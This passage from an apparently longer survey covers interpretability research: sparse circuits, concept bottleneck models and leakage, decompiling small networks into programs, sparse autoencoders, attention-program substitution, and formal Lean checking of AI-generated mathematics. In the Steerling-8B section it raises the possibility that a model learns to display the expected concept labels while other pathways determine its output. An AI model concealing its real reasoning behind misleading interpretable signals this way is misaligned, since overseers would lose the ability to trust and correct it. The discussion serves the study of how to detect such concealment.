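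Gao and colleagues found that the flexible circuits were faster when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. But their training method couldn't take full advantage of this, because it had to calculate an update for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which to keep. They expect better software to help. Special chips would help less, because the wiring needed to connect any two numbers leaves less room for arithmetic.

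Even unlimited computing power might not make complex behaviour readable. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for such behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and think it may "fundamentally defy simple description". Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, replied to leogao's post by asking how the method would scale to the circuits for a model's goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

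### Bridges to dense models

A sparse model would still be useful if people could use it to explain a dense model that takes less compute to run. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model and connected the two at every layer with bridges, which translate the dense model's internal activity into the sparse model's and back. Training rewarded the pair for making the same predictions as the dense model even when the calculation began in one model and finished in the other.

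They then changed a channel in the sparse model from "double quote" to "single quote" and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks also worked, but the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They suggest building sparse models for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, because explaining everything in a leading model this way would take too much compute.

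Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, skip the second model. They replace a dense table of weights, W, with two sparse tables whose product is nearly the same:

W ≈ A × B

The numbers that pass from A to B become the units of the circuit, and each has only a few connections on either side. Yan and colleagues report that the method matches earlier replacements using less than 1% of the data, and finds circuits with fewer connections. They applied it to single tables in a model with 27 billion weights. They replaced all the attention and neuron tables at once only in GPT-2, which is much smaller, and had to adjust the remaining weights afterwards.

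### Fewer active neurons

Other researchers leave the connections dense and limit how many neurons are active at once. In an early attempt in 2022, Anthropic introduced softmax linear units, which made strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. More neurons then each responded to a single concept, and the models predicted text about as well as before. But the other concepts could still be present in the weaker activity, where researchers were less likely to notice them.

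Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead built a small model in which only the eight most active of each layer's 8,192 neurons can affect the output for any token. They trained it on short children's stories. To measure how readable its neurons were, they had a language model describe each one from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted the stories equally well and 50% for random guessing.

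For the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons was enough to predict "eat" almost as confidently as the whole model. One of the neurons represented hunger, and reversing its activity made "eat" much less likely. In 15 other examples, the typical circuit had 12 neurons.

The readable model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the equally accurate dense one. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same accuracy. They think this suggests that large readable models may be feasible. But their models were tiny, and each neuron still connects to every channel, so the calculations between neurons remain much denser than in the OpenAI circuits.

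*Learning Transformer Programs*, by Dan Friedman and colleagues, introduced a stricter design in 2023. The parts of these transformers exchange discrete symbols instead of continuous numbers, so a computer can convert the trained network into a Python program. This restriction removes much of a normal transformer's flexibility, and the experiments covered only small problems such as sorting short lists and labelling words.

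### Deciding from named concepts

None of these methods specifies which concepts a network should use, so people have to work out afterwards what its parts mean. Wentworth raised the same difficulty with unlabelled Bayes nets. A concept bottleneck model avoids it by using concepts that people have named in advance. The model first predicts a value for each concept from the input, then makes its decision from those values alone. For example, to identify a bird, it might first estimate whether the bird has a yellow beak and black wings. Someone who sees that it got the beak wrong can correct that value, and the model then recomputes its answer.

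Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who introduced these models in 2020, reported accuracy competitive with normal networks in grading knee X-rays and identifying birds. Only the second step is readable. In the first, a network still recognises the yellow beak, without anyone having to understand how. People also have to choose the concepts and label them in the training data, work similar to that of Hoadley's credit analysts.

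If a bottleneck's list of concepts leaves out something important, accuracy suffers. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives this as the reason bottlenecks in language models often perform worse. But a bottleneck can also be more accurate than its listed concepts should allow, because other information gets through.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Its bottleneck contained labels for only two of the ten digits. If these are 3 and 4, a model that recognizes both perfectly and guesses on the other eight digits gets a fifth of the cases right, plus half of the rest. That 60% accuracy is the most these labels should allow, but the model in the experiment did much better.

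This is called leakage. It happens because the first step usually passes on probabilities, not yes-or-no answers. Suppose that two equally common species both have yellow beaks. If the network gives "yellow beak" a probability of 0.97 for one species and 0.91 for the other, the second step can tell them apart, even though a reader sees only that both have yellow beaks. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

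leakage = H(answer | yes-or-no concepts) − H(answer | yes-or-no concepts and probabilities)

where H is the remaining uncertainty. In the example, the yes-or-no concept leaves one bit of uncertainty and the probabilities leave none, so the leakage is one bit.

Rounding the probabilities to yes or no stops this kind of leakage but also removes any accuracy that came from it. Some designers instead represent each concept by a list of numbers, which restores accuracy. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), these richer concepts tend to leak more, and leakage makes a model harder to interpret and correct. Other designs add a path around the bottleneck, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats as another source of leakage. So high accuracy in a concept bottleneck is good evidence for readability only if researchers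 have also measured how much of that accuracy came from the named concepts.

### Language models built around concepts

A list of features may be enough to identify birds, but a language model has to write about any subject, so early versions handled narrower tasks. One design for classifying texts used GPT-4 to judge every concept in every text, which was so slow that its developers used only 250 samples per data set. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) instead trains a layer of neurons to match named concepts, so the finished model doesn't need another language model to label each text. These neurons contribute to the output through a weighted sum. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses a similar layer to control the properties of generated proteins, for which scientists already have measurable concepts.

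*Concept Layers* (2025) adds layers of concepts to an existing language model without any new weights to train. The paper reports that the modified model performs about as well as the original. However, the layers before and after the added ones remain as opaque as before.

The largest of these systems is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has eight billion weights, and its last stage expresses the model's internal activity as a sum of concepts before choosing the next token. Users can strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes over a hundred thousand concepts, far more than in earlier systems.

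*Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) claims that every token the model produces can be traced to its input, to concepts that people understand and to the training data. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports performance "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The company has also claimed that capability and interpretability improve together as models grow, based on experiments in which the largest models used about a thousand times as much computation as the smallest. If that holds, concept models avoid the enormous amount of computation that sparse weights require. But all these results come from the developer, and a model "within range" of others may still perform worse than the best ones.

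People named only some of the concepts in advance. *Steerling-8B Demo*, a page by an outside developer, describes the model's activity as a combination of known and unknown concepts, and Guide Labs' software documentation also mentions a small correction term. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the company easily found thousands of meaningful concepts the model had never been explicitly trained to learn, including British spelling and typing errors. People therefore have to interpret part of the model after training, as with a normal network.

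The forum post *Steerling-8B* raised a more serious objection. Training apparently rewards the model for activating concepts that match human labels, so it could learn to display the right labels while something else determines its output. The unknown concepts and the correction term could provide another route to the output, much like the path around a bottleneck.

Outsiders could test this by removing everything except the named concepts and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. They could also change one named concept at a time and check whether the model's text changes as the concept's name suggests. Both tests need only the finished model, which Guide Labs has published. Checking the claim about growth would be much harder, because the company did not release the training code.

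## Attempts to replace trained networks with explanations

Keeping only the named concepts in Steerling-8B would be one case of a more general test, in which researchers replace a network, or part of one, with an explanation of it and measure how much of the performance remains. The explanation has to be precise enough to run on a computer, not just plausible.

Researchers often report the recovery, which is the share of the performance lost by deleting part of a network that an explanation restores. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this for single weights. If deleting a layer raises a language model's loss from 2.0 to 4.0, and replacing the layer with an explanation gives a loss of 2.1, the recovery is 95%. But developers may have to multiply the computation used in training to lower a loss from 2.1 to 2.0, so a model with the explanation inside it could still be much worse than the original.

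A network and its explanation can also reach the same outputs by different steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. Matching outputs are enough for someone who only wants a readable program that performs well, but predicting what the existing network will do in an untested situation requires the steps to match as well.

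### Small networks turned into Python

The test is easiest to pass when the network does one small, exact task. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS, an automatic method for turning recurrent networks into Python programs. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a few numbers, its hidden state, as memory:

new state = f(old state, next item)

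output = g(new state)

Here f and g are small neural networks. MIPS works in four steps:

1. Train networks of many sizes on the task and keep the smallest one that gets every test case right.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its outputs. Many tables of weights compute the same function, and training ends up with an arbitrary one, so MIPS converts the table to a standard form and rounds weights that are almost whole numbers.
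3. Record the hidden states on many inputs and look for bits or whole numbers in them. If a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Write f and g as tables of these bits or whole numbers, find a short formula for each table, and put the formulas into a Python loop.

In the network trained to add two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits: the digit to output and the digit to carry. The resulting program uses ordinary column-by-column addition. Given the two input digits and the previous carry, it outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. Michaud and colleagues then used verification software to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length, which testing the network could not have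 shown.

The simplification in step 2 makes the programs much easier to read. Without it, the program for adding up the last five numbers began with constants such as 198 and 483 and mixed several variables in almost every line. The simplified program just stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given example inputs and outputs and three attempts to write a program, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. In the published version, Michaud and Tegmark (2024) call the method a proof of concept.

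MIPS failed on tasks that included finding the largest number so far, checking whether brackets balance, and adding in bases 3 to 7. People can write a short program for each of these, so the failures aren't evidence that the tasks need unreadable programs. In some cases, noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries into the tables. Michaud and colleagues say that a person could still recognise the function from such a table, but MIPS needed an exact match. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, which MIPS can't represent.

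Another obstacle may have been the search in step 3, where MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bit patterns. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. MIPS found a program that checks whether the last three bits contain an odd number of ones, but not one that does the same for the last four.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) handled continuous quantities by designing a transformer to be converted into code. During training, each attention unit gradually settles on copying one earlier value, and each small group of neurons combines only two values. Software then checks whether each attention unit copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value, and fits a formula to each group of neurons. Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to those of MIPS on the tasks that both methods can handle.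 But like Friedman's transformer programs, the method requires a specially designed transformer, so it can't explain existing transformers trained in the normal way.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) started from small transformers with GPT-2's standard design. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, which can select earlier positions, combine the information found there, and transform the result at each position.

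The first step is to translate the whole network into this language, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. The translation is exact if fixed linear formulas can replace the network's normalisation steps, which rescale its internal activity. However, the resulting program can be far too long to read. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

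They then deleted every line that had little effect on the output and replaced the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations where possible. Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which count the characters and output the most common one. The huge size of the larger network's translation therefore didn't show that the network did anything complicated. As explanations, Orfanos's decision trees had the same weakness, because a mechanical translation includes every path the network could use.

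The program for sorting a list is also easy to follow. For each number, the program finds the next larger number in the input. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it starts with the smallest number, 4, which leads to 9, then 10, then 15, and it stops there because nothing is larger than 15.

Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program matched the network's predictions at every position that mattered. They used both algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, and formal languages, where the network has to predict which symbols may come next under an exact rule, for example that all brackets must be properly nested.

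| Kind of task | Networks that handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Networks that did not | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues interpret the zeros as a finding about transformers rather than a weakness of the method. A network that fails on longer inputs has probably learned many tricks that work only at the lengths it was trained on, and no short program can describe them all. When the programs had to match the networks only at the training lengths, Huang and colleagues could decompile only some of these networks.

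But the method also failed on five networks that did handle longer inputs. It worked for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but failed for brackets nested up to three deep because replacing the normalisation steps changed that network too much. Depth three surely doesn't need a more complicated program than depth four. So decompilation can fail because of an accident of training or a limit of the method, even when the task is simple.

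All of these networks had at most four layers. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be equivalent to a simple RASP program, because its training data are too varied. But they expect it may contain short programs for particular tasks. For example, their program for copying a string finds where the current symbol occurred earlier and outputs the symbol that followed it. Other researchers have found attention units that do this in real language models.

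### Rules that disagree with their network

Networks that classify noisy data have no exact program to recover, so researchers look for a good approximation instead. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) evolved lists of if-then rules to match neural networks on three sets of medical records. The networks were small, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. An evolutionary algorithm kept 100 lists at a time, combined and altered them for 200 generations, and favoured those that agreed with the network most often and used the fewest conditions. A condition might be that the patient is over 60.

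They trained the networks on patients whose measurements were near the middle of the range and tested them on similar patients and on patients with extreme values. These are the accuracies when the middle group contained 90% of the data:

| Data set | Network, similar patients | Rules, similar patients | Network, extreme patients | Rules, extreme patients | Conditions in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
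| Breast cancer | 97.9% | 96.1% | 88.7% | 93.7% | 1.9 |
| Heart disease | 88.0% | 86.8% | 74.4% | 83.1% | 6.5 |
| Diabetes | 72.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 13.9 |

The numbers are averages over ten runs. When the algorithm rewarded only agreement with the network, the rules had 73 to 101 conditions and were mostly no more accurate.

Rules made of a few conditions came within two percentage points of each network's accuracy on similar patients and did better on extreme ones. This fits the benchmark results for other small models and suggests that readable programs can compete on medical tables. The rules are less convincing as an explanation of the networks. On extreme heart patients, the rules were right in 83.1% of cases and the network in 74.4%, so they must have disagreed on at least 8.7% of these patients. A doctor who used the rules to predict the network's output would be misled in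 many of the cases where the network is wrong.

The network may not have been necessary either. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules directly from the patients' records, again favoring rules with few conditions. These rules scored 95.7%, 86.9% and 70.8% on similar patients, about the same as the rules that imitated a network.

Training rules on a network's outputs is more useful when the original records are no longer available. Kodavanti and colleagues generated random patients, recorded the network's outputs for them and evolved rules to match. Accuracy on real patients in the middle group fell to 88.3%, 83.3% and 70.5%. They suspect the rules copied the network's behaviour on combinations of measurements that hardly any real patient has, where the network had little training data.

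### Features in place of activity

No one knows how to convert a large language model into a list of rules, so researchers replace its parts with something easier to read. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many:

features = max(0, A × activity + a)

rebuilt activity = B × features + b

Training adjusts the tables A and B and the lists a and b so that the rebuilt activity is close to the original and only a few features are active at once. The features are often easier to name than neurons, because an autoencoder can give separate features to concepts that share a neuron.

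Researchers test an autoencoder by putting its reconstruction of the model's activity back into the model and letting the model continue from there. In 2024 OpenAI did this with an autoencoder of 16 million features, trained on the activity at one point in GPT-4. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. Anthropic's largest autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, also from 2024, had up to 34 million features and used fewer than 300 of them for a typical token. They accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activity at one layer.

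The unexplained part contains some structure that the autoencoders miss. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that a linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activity, and that larger autoencoders mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones. The autoencoders may miss this structure because they can represent only certain kinds of concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that concepts are rarely active and that the model stores them as directions that can be added together. If a model stores some concepts differently, adding more features may not help much.

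### Tracing a calculation

An autoencoder describes a model's activity at one point but not how the model gets from one point to the next. A transcoder takes the input of a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output through a few active features, so it can replace the layer. Anthropic's circuit-tracing work from March 2025 used transcoders whose features can also contribute directly to later layers. Substituting these transcoders for all the neuron layers produces a replacement model, in which researchers can trace how one feature activates another.

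In a test on an 18-layer model, Anthropic's best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time, which is a large loss of performance. Small errors can build up because an error in an early layer changes the input to later layers.

To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing activity back to the replacement model at every layer, as unexplained error terms, and copy the original model's attention patterns, which makes the output identical. Then they draw a graph of the features that influenced the answer. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows features for Texas leading to features that promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the features affected the answer in the expected way.

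Anthropic reported that the graphs gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and that even these accounts covered only a small part of what the model was doing. Understanding a graph also took a few hours, even though the prompts were only tens of words long. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which accounts were satisfying, so the fraction doesn't measure how much of the model can be understood. A graph could fail to explain a prompt because the important calculation was in the error terms, or in how the model determined where to attend, which the graphs take as given.

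### Programs for attention

A transformer's attention layers consist of many units called heads. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each token. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, examples of a head's strongest weights and asked it for a Python program that would produce the same pattern from the text alone. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

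They scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern:

overlap = sum of the smaller weights / sum of the larger weights

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the program gives them 0.5 each, the overlap is (0.5 + 0.3) / (0.7 + 0.5), or 67%. The best programs had an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B, which has about three billion parameters, so they matched the heads of larger models more closely. Hayes and colleagues suggest that this is because each head has a narrower function when a model has more of them.

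They then replaced heads with programs, beginning with the best matches, and ran the models. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on simple children's stories. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so a 16% rise adds about 0.15 to the loss. With programs of the wrong type, replacing only 5% to 10% of the heads raised perplexity more than tenfold.

Many heads contribute little, so a harder test is to compare the programs with simply deleting the same heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs always did better than deletion. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Many of the heads that the programs match best attend mostly to the first token of the text, whatever it is, and Hayes and colleagues think the model would work almost as well without them. On multiple-choice tests of science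 and common sense, replacing 30% to 40% of the heads made no significant difference, but deleting the first third or half made no significant difference in TinyLlama and GPT-2 either.

The programs also replace only the part of the network that determines where each head attends. The original weights still determine what the head copies from there and what the neurons do with it. The best program for a head was almost always one written for a different head (95.8% of cases in GPT-2), so some of the programs may be general patterns that happen to overlap with the attention of many heads.

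### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Substitution tests measure average performance on a sample of inputs. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, based on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without running it on every input.

Researchers tested whether understanding a network can shorten proofs of its accuracy, using small transformers that find the largest number in a list. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. If a researcher knows that the network attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to, a proof can cover many lists at once by checking that even the most distracting smaller numbers can't outweigh the largest. The number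 of steps in one such proof scales with 64³ (262,144) instead of 64⁴. The saving is much bigger for longer lists, since there are about 10¹⁸ lists of ten numbers.

An explanation can then be measured by how much computation the proof takes and how close the accuracy it guarantees is to the real accuracy. Leaving something out of the explanation makes the proof shorter but weakens its guarantee, because the proof has to cover the worst case for whatever is omitted. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof and applied them to 151 networks trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of similar length.

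The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure added up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer leads by 1.0 and that four unexplained effects can each change the lead by up to 0.3. In practice the effects mostly cancel, and the network is nearly always right. But a proof has to assume that all four reduce the lead, by a total of 1.2, so it can't guarantee that the right answer wins. A large language model has far more such effects. An explanation may therefore let an engineer make accurate predictions and still not provide a useful proof.

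### Whether an explanation always exists

All these methods assume that the network contains something people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a general version of this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and tools, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude systems beyond some level of "explanatory complexity", but leave defining that level to future work.

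They argue that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak form of the principle, but they offer no arguments that the principle is true. They say the project would fail if networks relied mainly on what they call alien concepts, which no explanation could make understandable. They also argue that a network that generalises must have picked up regularities in its data, and that a regularity allows a shorter description, but they accept that a short description need not help anyone understand.

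The small transformers are the best evidence for the principle. Those that handled longer inputs usually contained a short, familiar program, and those that failed on longer inputs never contained one. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's moves are weaker evidence that people can learn concepts that a network found without human help. However, Huang and Michaud and their colleagues chose tasks for which people already knew a short program. Their results show that a network can learn such a program where one exists, but are little evidence about tasks such as writing a good poem, for which nobody knows a short program.

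The results for language models are harder to interpret because a replacement can perform badly for several reasons. The method may have missed a short explanation, as MIPS did with a noisy table that a person could have read. The network may have learned something messier than the task requires, like the transformers that worked only at familiar lengths. A different network might then be easier to explain. Or the task may need a long program regardless of the method or network. For example, a model that stores a billion unrelated facts would need a long program, though a person could still read each fact. That would satisfy explanatory optimism, but an autoencoder with too few features would still perform badly as a replacement.

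A working replacement proves that a readable substitute exists at the accuracy measured, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that none exists, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every task. Chaitin's work on incompleteness even implies that a consistent set of axioms can't prove, for any particular string, that its shortest description is longer than a certain limit. Theorists can prove such minimum lengths only for restricted formats, such as decision trees. The unexplained 35% of a layer's activity therefore shows that current explanations are incomplete, but not that part of a language model is beyond human understanding. Nobody has shown, however, that the unexplained part will be as readable as the part already explained.

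How complete an explanation has to be depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim by Dmitry Vaintrob that people can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. A program that attends to the first token describes many of GPT-2's heads well on average, but the same heads may do something else on rare words. Missing such exceptions barely raises the average loss. If a replacement's loss is higher by 10 on one token in a million, its average loss rises by only 0.00001.

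## Systems that keep an opaque part inside a readable frame

When nobody can yet turn a network into readable code, engineers can still limit it to one task, such as scoring a game position, and write the rest of the system as an ordinary program. How much this helps depends on which tasks need the network and whether people can check its output.

### Search and judgement in AlphaGo

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a tree search with neural networks. Anyone who knows the rules can replay a sequence of moves from the search on a board. But the search relies on a network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network gives Black a 62% chance of winning, nobody can explain why the estimate isn't 45%, because it depends on patterns from a huge number of earlier games.

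Programmers could make AlphaGo print a few lines of play that end well for Black, as reasons for the network's 62% estimate. But if they chose those lines to match the estimate, the explanation would be post hoc, and an expert could refute every line without changing the estimate. Programmers could also shift computing time from the network to the search, which would make more of the decision readable but probably weaken the program.

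Perhaps perception and judgement have to stay opaque, while planning and composition (putting partial results together) don't. Stockfish fits this idea, since its search is hand-written and its evaluation is neural.

Judgement can also be readable, as in additive credit models and Stockfish's old evaluation, and planning and composition don't always happen in readable code. GraphCast, for example, combines everything it has learned about the weather inside a network. Networks seem hardest to replace with readable code when they weigh a great many weak cues that nobody has named, such as the pixels of a photograph or the arrangement of stones on a Go board.

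### Trees whose tests are questions

Language models let designers put this kind of weighing behind a question in plain English. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners*, built decision trees in which every test is an instruction to a language model. The model reads the instruction and the input, and its answer determines which branch to follow. A language model also writes the instructions:

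1. Show the model labelled examples and ask it to summarise rules that separate the classes.
2. Apply the rules to the training examples and send each one down the branch for its predicted class.
3. Find the branch with the most errors, show the model only the examples there, and ask for new rules. Repeat.

In an invented example, a model must tell apart three species, A, B and C, in pictures from a video game. The first instruction is "answer A if the creature walks on two legs and B if it walks on four". Species C also walks on four legs, so its pictures cause errors in B's branch. The new instruction for that branch is "answer C if the creature has two horns, and B otherwise". For a picture of a four-legged creature with two horns, the model first answers B, then C as its final prediction. A reader can see that the prediction depends on legs and horns.

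Wang and colleagues tested the method on creatures from Palworld, a game released after most of the language models' training data ended. They also asked people to classify the pictures by following the learned rules. These are averages over seven sets of pictures:

| Method | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy with its rules |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, which looks for learned image patches | 84.3% | 72.7% |
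| Tree of questions, Gemini writes and answers | 84.8% | not reported |
| Tree of questions, GPT-4V writes and Gemini answers | 95.7% | 90.4% |

With Gemini in both roles, the tree of questions scored only half a point higher than ProtoTree, an earlier readable image classifier. Nearly all of the gain came from having the stronger GPT-4V write the rules.

Splitting the decision into readable steps improved accuracy. With Gemini, the best method that put everything into one instruction scored 64.4%, about 20 points less than the tree. On text tasks with GPT-3.5, the tree beat the best single instruction by about five points. Most trees needed no more than three steps.

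But Wang and colleagues didn't compare their trees with an unrestricted network trained on the same examples, so the results don't measure how much interpretability reduces performance. The trees were also unreliable on harder tasks. Given written descriptions of similar birds, they chose the right species 61% to 80% of the time, depending on the group.

Whether such a rule is readable depends on the question it asks. People can see whether a creature has horns, and their 90.4% accuracy suggests that the words contain most of what the program has learned. However, the language model sees the whole picture, so its answer about horns might depend partly on colour or background, much as extra information leaks through a concept bottleneck. A reader would then mispredict the program whenever those cues conflicted with the horns. Researchers could measure this by having people answer the same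 questions about the same pictures and comparing each answer with the model's, since a person and the model can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual pictures.

This check only works for questions that people can answer. If a tree includes the question "Does this scan look malignant?", the opaque model makes the whole diagnosis, even though the question is in plain English.

### Proposing and checking proofs

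An opaque component is less of a problem if a simple program can check its output, as AlphaEvolve's scoring function does. Formal mathematics allows a much stricter check.

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A small program at its centre, the kernel, checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, write the numbers as a = 2m and b = 2n. Then

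a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n)

The kernel confirms that each step follows from the definition of "even" or from an earlier theorem, such as the distributive law. It would reject a step that replaced 2m + 2n with 2mn. A network can therefore propose thousands of bad proofs and waste only computing time. Anyone who relies on an accepted proof has to trust the kernel, which specialists can read, but doesn't have to trust the network.

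Without such a checker, people have to find the mistakes. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language and three former winners graded them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean instead.

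Grading is harder for research problems. OpenAI tried the ten problems of a challenge called First Proof and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. For another round, paid experts spent two days at Harvard grading solutions from four AI systems. Lauren Williams, a mathematician involved, told Scientific American that such grading is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

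OpenAI then began to publish machine-checked proofs of research results. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the company released ten results in August 2026 on problems open for at least a decade, all with Lean proofs. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17.

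On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so the company claimed results on about 9% of the problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

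The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on such an error. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven relevant and that only one had a Lean proof.

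Formal checking currently covers less than half of the results in this collection. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but worries about serious errors in the unchecked ones.

### Correct proofs that people don't understand

A proof can pass the kernel without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true. People can read the theorem and the checker, but they may not be able to follow the proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes many recent papers by AI systems as "almost impenetrable to human minds". According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines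 of research without producing new techniques or understanding.

A written explanation alongside the Lean proof doesn't fully solve this, because the two can differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate the problem with the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1

The claim is true, but they wrote a faulty proof. They factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that neither factor can be negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, to write their proof in Lean, the model produced a valid proof with the correct factorisation. Someone told only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original proof was right.

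Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. For one estimate, the written paper assumes control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version assumes five and so proves something weaker. For another, the two versions have different formulas and different arguments for them. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its model may have found two different proofs. But mathematicians who want to learn from the written version are reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

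### Saying exactly what to check

The kernel confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. People still have to check that nobody has added a convenient axiom or left a step unproved, and that the theorem means what they intended. For example, in Lean's whole numbers, which start at zero, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different.

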